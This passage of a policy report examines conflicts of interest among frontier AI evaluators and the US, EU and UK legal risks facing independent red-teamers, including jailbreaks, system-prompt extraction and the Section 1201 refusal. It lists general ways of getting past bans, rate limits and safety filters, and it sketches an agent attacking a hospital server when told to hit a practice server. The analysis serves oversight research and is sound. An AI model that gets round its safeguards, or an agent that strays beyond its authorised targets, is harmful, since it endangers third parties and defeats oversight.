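The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard asks about too few kinds. He also has a broader complaint about the Forum's twelve members, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates with a map of funders and job moves. He says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy,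 a charitable funder.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details. He asks how people would react if investors in oil or tobacco companies funded the charities that paid for studies of those industries. He says his concern is the structure and how legitimate it looks to the public, and he does not claim that any particular finding was false.

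The funding structure is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't show which way an evaluator would lean. Donors who worry about catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find danger, while donors with shares in a developer may prefer reassurance. Some donors may want both. A critic of the industry and a critic of AI safety groups could therefore expect opposite biases from the same funding ties.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence of their rules on independence. His reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), lists gaps in the document. The most obvious is that the employment question covers only the present. An evaluator who left OpenAI last week, or who had a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "no". By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous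 48 months.

He names people to whom this applies:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and received a credit on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.

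Bak-Coleman's source for the last case is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment. METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist question did not require it. That is to METR's credit, but it also supports his point that the question is too narrow. Disclosure doesn't settle whether someone negotiating for a job with a company should assess it at all.

AEF-1 forbids the company under review from controlling an evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman points to US medical guideline panels, where a member with ties to a competing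 manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

He also objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that it cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The access problem is the hardest to fix by rewriting a checklist, because an evaluator that discloses every payment can still worry about whether the developer will invite it back.

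The gap he leaves on past employment would be easy to close by asking evaluators to disclose it. The journals he cites already ask for disclosure, which would exclude nobody and take an evaluator a few minutes.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such conflicts change what auditors report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

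The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a different system, in which they allocated auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

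Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. In response, the plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters.

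This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. For example, central payment might have had little effect without the re-checks.

Frontier AI also differs from pollution in ways that make the Gujarat system harder to copy. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. With AI, two good teams can get different scores from the same model because one built better tools, and no law sets a limit on the scores. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations can evaluate them. Gujarat's auditors were falsifying simple measurements on a large scale, and nobody has shown anything similar among AI evaluators. AI evaluators are more likely to word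 a finding cautiously or leave a question unasked, which a re-check might not detect.

### Comparing the remedies

A hypothetical example shows what each remedy would change. Birch, a small evaluator, earns $3 million a year from one developer. It expects a 90% chance of having its contract renewed after a favourable report and a 50% chance after a critical one, so writing a critical report costs it an expected $1.2 million in revenue.

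Paying Birch from a common pool would not reduce that cost if the developer still chose who received the money, because Birch would lose just as much by displeasing the developer. If a regulator assigned evaluators by lottery, the report would not affect Birch's chance of more work, so the expected cost would be zero. A three-year term would remove the pressure until the contract came up for renewal. With a non-renewable term, the only remaining pressure would come from any hope of a later job at the developer.

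| Remedy | What it would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer could no longer pick a lenient evaluator or drop a critical one | Officials could favour lenient evaluators themselves |
| Pooled fees | The developer would not pay its own evaluator | The developer might still choose who gets the money |
| Fixed terms | The developer could not end the work early because of a finding | Evaluators might still want a renewal or a job |
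| Licensing | Unqualified or badly conflicted firms could lose the right to do the work | Developers could choose the most lenient licensed firm |
| Disclosure of limits | Readers would learn about payments, refusals and redactions | The evaluator's incentives would stay the same |

Having a regulator assign evaluators looks like the most powerful remedy, but it needs a law, because companies could otherwise turn the evaluators away. It also needs a large enough pool. If eight organisations were competent to test a developer's models and five had recently worked for it or a rival, a lottery could draw from only the other three.

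Pooled funding already has several supporters, including Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first capital. No single company could then cut off funding to an evaluator that criticised it. But the contributors would all have an interest in lenient reviews, so they should not decide who receives grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes making one body responsible for accreditation and funding. A compulsory levy, like the one that will help pay for New York's new office, would stop companies from leaving the pool after a bad year.

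Licensing is further along. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the independent verification model, wants government oversight because he fears that evaluators who rely on the big laboratories for revenue would "start rubber-stamping stuff". An evaluator that can lose its licence for careless work has a reason to resist that pressure. But some of the pressure would remain under the federal FRONTIER Act, which would still let each developer hire its own verifier. Plants in Gujarat also chose their own auditors from those the state had approved.

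Disclosure is the weakest remedy on its own, but evaluators can adopt it without waiting for anyone. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for disclosing how the evaluator was selected, its pay and conflicts of interest, its level of access, and how much time and computing power it had. Evaluators could add who had final say over the text and, as Transluce has promised to do, what they asked for and did not get. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare developers by how much they refused, and turning away a critic would do some harm to a company's reputation.

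Re-checking is also worth trying, because it was part of the Gujarat package and needs neither a regulator nor a large pool of evaluators. A developer could keep a copy of the tested model, and a second organisation could repeat ten of the first one's 50 tasks, chosen at random after the first report was final. Both teams could then be asked to explain any differences in their scores, which would not prove leniency because the second team might have better tools.

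## Legal risks for independent red-teamers, and what a safe harbour would change

An evaluator with a contract can negotiate over what she may test and publish, but an uninvited red-teamer has only the company's terms of service, which often forbid the tests she wants to run. Her legal risk depends on how she tests. Amara, the hypothetical linguist who checks whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests in minority languages, is a fairly typical case. For a study like hers, most of the legal risks in the United States look smaller than researchers fear, but they grow quickly if a test reaches other people's data or computers.

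### Computer crime after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorisation, to obtain information. A company can also sue under it, usually if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

For years, courts disagreed about whether people broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using a computer they were allowed to access for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court largely settled the question in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorisation, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his reason was improper. It described access as a gate that is either up or down, but did not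 decide whether a contract can restrict access or only a technical barrier can.

Amara breaks the chatbot's terms by asking forbidden questions, but she probably doesn't break the CFAA, because she has an account and the chatbot answers anyone who has one. Her risk would rise if she manipulated the chatbot into showing her another customer's files, or if the company banned her and she came back under a new account. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the firm Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook ordered it in writing to stop. It is unclear how much of that reasoning survives *Van Buren*.

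### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

On 19 May 2022, the U.S. Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, gives the definition of good faith that Longpre and colleagues adapted for their safe harbour. The definition covers only people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and who do so in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner.

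The Justice Department also said that breaching a website's terms is not enough for a federal charge. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links several of the situations in which prosecutors should not bring charges to the *Van Buren* decision.

HackerOne (2024) argued that the policy concerns research done for security, so it may not fully protect people who test for other harms, such as bias, toxic content and misinformation. Amara's study would probably qualify, because attackers can exploit a safeguard that fails in one language. She would be less clearly protected if she tested whether a chatbot that screens job applications marks down people who write in a minority language, because that flaw, though serious, is not obviously a security flaw.

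The gap is narrower if Amara has only broken the chatbot's terms, because the department's position is that this alone does not justify a charge, whatever she was studying. One of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, which is a natural way to test them for discrimination. The protection for security research matters more once a researcher has bypassed a real barrier, and a bias researcher who has done so is less protected.

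In October 2024, the US Department of Justice was revising its 2017 guidance on vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover AI, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. Nicole Argentieri, a senior official in its criminal division, said the department would ask researchers and companies about their concerns, including whether criminal laws might apply to good-faith AI red-teaming.

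The 2022 announcement is now in the department's online archive, under a notice that the information may be outdated. Archiving a press release does not repeal a policy, but Amara's lawyer would want to check the current text. The department can change such a policy without a vote in Congress. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, and it does not stop a company from suing, as Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned.

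### Contracts, trade secrets and forbidden content

Breach of contract is probably the easiest claim for a company to prove. Amara accepted the terms when she opened her account and broke them with her first forbidden request. But a company suing for breach normally has to show how much money it lost, and a few hundred chatbot replies cost very little. Closing her account would be much cheaper than suing.

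Contract claims sometimes succeed where computer-crime claims fail. LinkedIn tried for years to stop the data company hiQ from copying LinkedIn users' public profiles. An appeals court concluded in 2022 that the copying probably did not violate the CFAA, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

To win a trade-secret claim, a company has to show that someone acquired a valuable secret by improper means, or used or disclosed it in breach of a duty. Amara's refusal rates are her own observations, so this risk seems remote for her. Researchers who get a model to reveal its system prompt, or who publish something they learned under a confidentiality agreement, are more exposed. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used crafted prompts to extract confidential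 instructions. Federal trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, but courts have had little chance to decide whether it covers manipulating a chatbot.

Good intentions protect testers least under laws that ban certain content. In Britain, and in many cases in the United States, it is a crime to generate sexual images of children, and testers have no general research defence. They therefore can't safely confirm that a model will produce such images, because the images themselves would be illegal. By contrast, asking a chatbot to write attack code is usually lawful if the researcher neither uses it nor gives it to someone who will.

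### The Copyright Office's refusal

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be copyrighted, so researchers worried that a jailbreak might break this rule. A court can award damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If Amara sent 50 requests in each of ten languages, and a court counted every request as a separate act, she would owe between $100,000 and $1.25 million.

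Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this rule on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the exemption would also have covered sharing the findings and techniques. HackerOne, other industry groups and several academics asked for a wider exemption that included other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

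Groups representing app makers and copyright owners opposed the petition. They argued that it was too broad, since manufacturers now build AI into so many products that an exemption might reach DVD players. They also argued that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot waive.

In October 2024, the Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out her reasons. She considered the research valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. But a company that runs a closed service can ban a researcher whether or not Section 1201 applies, so an exemption would not restore a banned researcher's account. The Register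 also found that the methods researchers had described probably did not count as circumvention.

| Barrier | How a researcher gets past it | Why Section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Opens a new account after a ban, or borrows a colleague's | A login system does control access, but someone who enters valid credentials has not bypassed it. |
| Limit on the rate of requests | Waits longer between requests, or switches internet address | The limit requires users to hold back, not to supply something to get in. Waiting is closer to compliance. |
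| Filters, system prompts and safety training | Words a request so that the model answers it | A nearly endless variety of prompts gets through anyway, and the system seems to process a jailbreak like any other prompt. |
| Safety training | Fine-tunes the model on new examples | Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the training, so it is unlikely to be an effective control on access. |

The Register found that Section 1201 does not cover people who open new accounts after a ban, but added that she was not endorsing the practice. They might still breach a contract or, if a court followed the Power Ventures decision, violate the CFAA. A researcher who hacked into the login system itself could, however, violate Section 1201.

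NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult on these exemptions, supported enabling the research. It agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but, unlike the Register, thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model not to reveal it. That case is harder than Amara's because the researcher gains access to hidden text that may be copyrighted, while Amara only gets an answer the model should have refused.

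NTIA also suggested interpreting an existing exemption for security research to cover at least some tests for bias. The Register declined, partly because that exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the system operator's permission. People who test closed services without an invitation don't meet either condition.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning behind the refusal to grant an exemption "actually good news" for researchers, which seems largely right. The Register worried that an exemption could wrongly imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law. But her view does not bind the courts, and she reached it on what she called a thin record.

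The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round and published a notice on 28 October 2026 that groups the new and expanded requests into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters had until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which she will consider from scratch. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption among those up for renewal, so that exemption should continue until October 2030. Any new exemption would probably not take effect before October 2027, and anyone who wants one for AI research will need better evidence than the petitioners offered in 2024.

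### How far fear of the law stops research

The petitioners' best evidence was about account suspensions. In *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiments partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. They did not report suspensions when testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and they did not say that the law had deterred them.

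Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, opened two more accounts and finished his project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action. The Register found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened or pursued Southen under Section 1201 for opening the accounts.

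The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that supported the petition, argued that the large number of signatories to that year's open letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The letter shows that many researchers want protection, but not how many have dropped a project. NTIA gave more weight than the Register did to academics who said that Section 1201 deterred them. The Register replied that their statements were vague and gave no example of research that the rule had stopped.

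In a survey published in 2016 by a working group convened by NTIA, 60% of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. This suggests that fear of legal action can change behaviour, but the survey was about reporting bugs in conventional software. Those who were deterred from disclosing flaws might still have tested the software and kept quiet about the results.

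No AI developer seems to have publicly sued an independent red-teamer over a good-faith test. OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking its products in 2024, but the newspaper was already suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and had tested the models to gather evidence. The OpenEvidence case was between competitors. A closer parallel comes from social media, where X, which has the same owner as the AI developer xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over critical research that relied partly on collecting data from the site. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024, but the organisation still had to pay for its defence.

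A few such cases could deter careful people even if the companies lost them all. A university lawyer advising Amara will probably look at what the terms permit as well as how often companies sue. Still, account closures are much better documented than lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged in their safe-harbour paper that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions, and the Register quoted that passage as a reason to refuse the exemption.

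### Protection for testers in Europe and Britain

The EU Code of Practice's ban on retaliation covers lawsuits and suspensions. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. That is shorter than the 90 days Longpre and colleagues describe as usual.

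But the promise covers only evaluators who obtain access under the Code, and companies assess the applications. It would not protect Amara if she opened an ordinary account and started testing. The promise also does not change European countries' criminal laws, so an evaluator who generated illegal images could still be prosecuted.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate images of child abuse. Without authorisation, a developer that tests its model before release might commit a crime if the model generates such an image. Authorisation would let testers look for this flaw before offenders find it.

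The scheme is deliberately narrow, to keep offenders from posing as testers. It would not help an independent researcher without official approval, and it does not change Britain's hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

### What each kind of protection can remove

A safe harbour could come from a company's promise, a policy for prosecutors, a regulator's exemption or a statute. In the table, the company's promise includes both the legal and the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose. The prosecutors' policy is the Justice Department's, and the exemption is the kind Weiss requested under Section 1201. No safe-harbour statute exists, so the last column shows what Congress could do.

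| Risk | Company's promise | Prosecutors' policy | Regulatory exemption | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Removes most of it, if the company keeps its word | No effect | No effect | Could require companies to keep testers' accounts open |
| Suit for breach of terms | Removes it for that company | No effect | No effect | Could make terms that forbid good-faith testing unenforceable |
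| Federal charges under the CFAA | Reduces it, by treating the test as authorised | Removes most of it for security research; less certain for bias | No effect | Could remove it |
| Company's suit under the CFAA | Removes it for that company | No effect | No effect | Could remove it |
| Section 1201 claim | Removes it for works that the company owns | No effect | Removes it for the act of circumvention, but not for distributing tools | Could remove both |
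| Trade-secret claim | Removes it for the company's own secrets | No effect | No effect | Could remove it |
| Prosecution for illegal content | No effect | No effect | No effect | Could remove it for authorised testers, as Britain proposed |
| Claims by third parties | No effect, though the company could agree to pay | No effect | No effect | Could limit them, at the victims' expense |

A company's promise would help Amara most. It removes the two risks she is most likely to face, suspension and a dispute over the terms, and no regulator or legislature has to act first. The exemption the Copyright Office refused would have helped her least, because it addressed a claim that probably does not apply to her work. A statute could cover far more than either, but Congress would have to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, and attackers would try to qualify.

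A company cannot waive liability for harm to someone else. Suppose Amara later tests a web-browsing agent made by Rowan, the developer that adopted both safe harbours. She tells the agent to break into a practice server she has set up, but it attacks a hospital's server instead, much as agents in the UK institute's July test acted against a real open-source project. Rowan can give up its own right to sue Amara, but it cannot authorise her to enter the hospital's computers or waive the hospital's claims.

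Whether Amara committed a crime would depend largely on her intent. The CFAA mainly punishes intentional access, and she meant to attack only her own server. If she saw the agent attack the hospital and let it continue, her legal risk would be much greater. The Justice Department's policy might not help her even if she stopped the agent at once, because a test that gave a capable agent unrestricted internet access may not have been "designed to avoid any harm". The hospital could also sue her for negligence, and the policy would not protect her from that because it applies only to prosecutors.

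Rowan could agree to pay Amara's legal costs and any damages she owed. The hospital would keep its claim, and the company that built the agent would bear the cost. HackerOne's terms already commit companies to supporting researchers against third-party claims, but that support can fall far short of paying their legal costs and damages. Congress could instead bar the hospital from suing, but the hospital would then bear the cost of an experiment it never agreed to. A fairer rule would limit a tester's liability only if she had isolated the agent from outside systems, and would have the developer or an insurer compensate anyone the agent still harmed.
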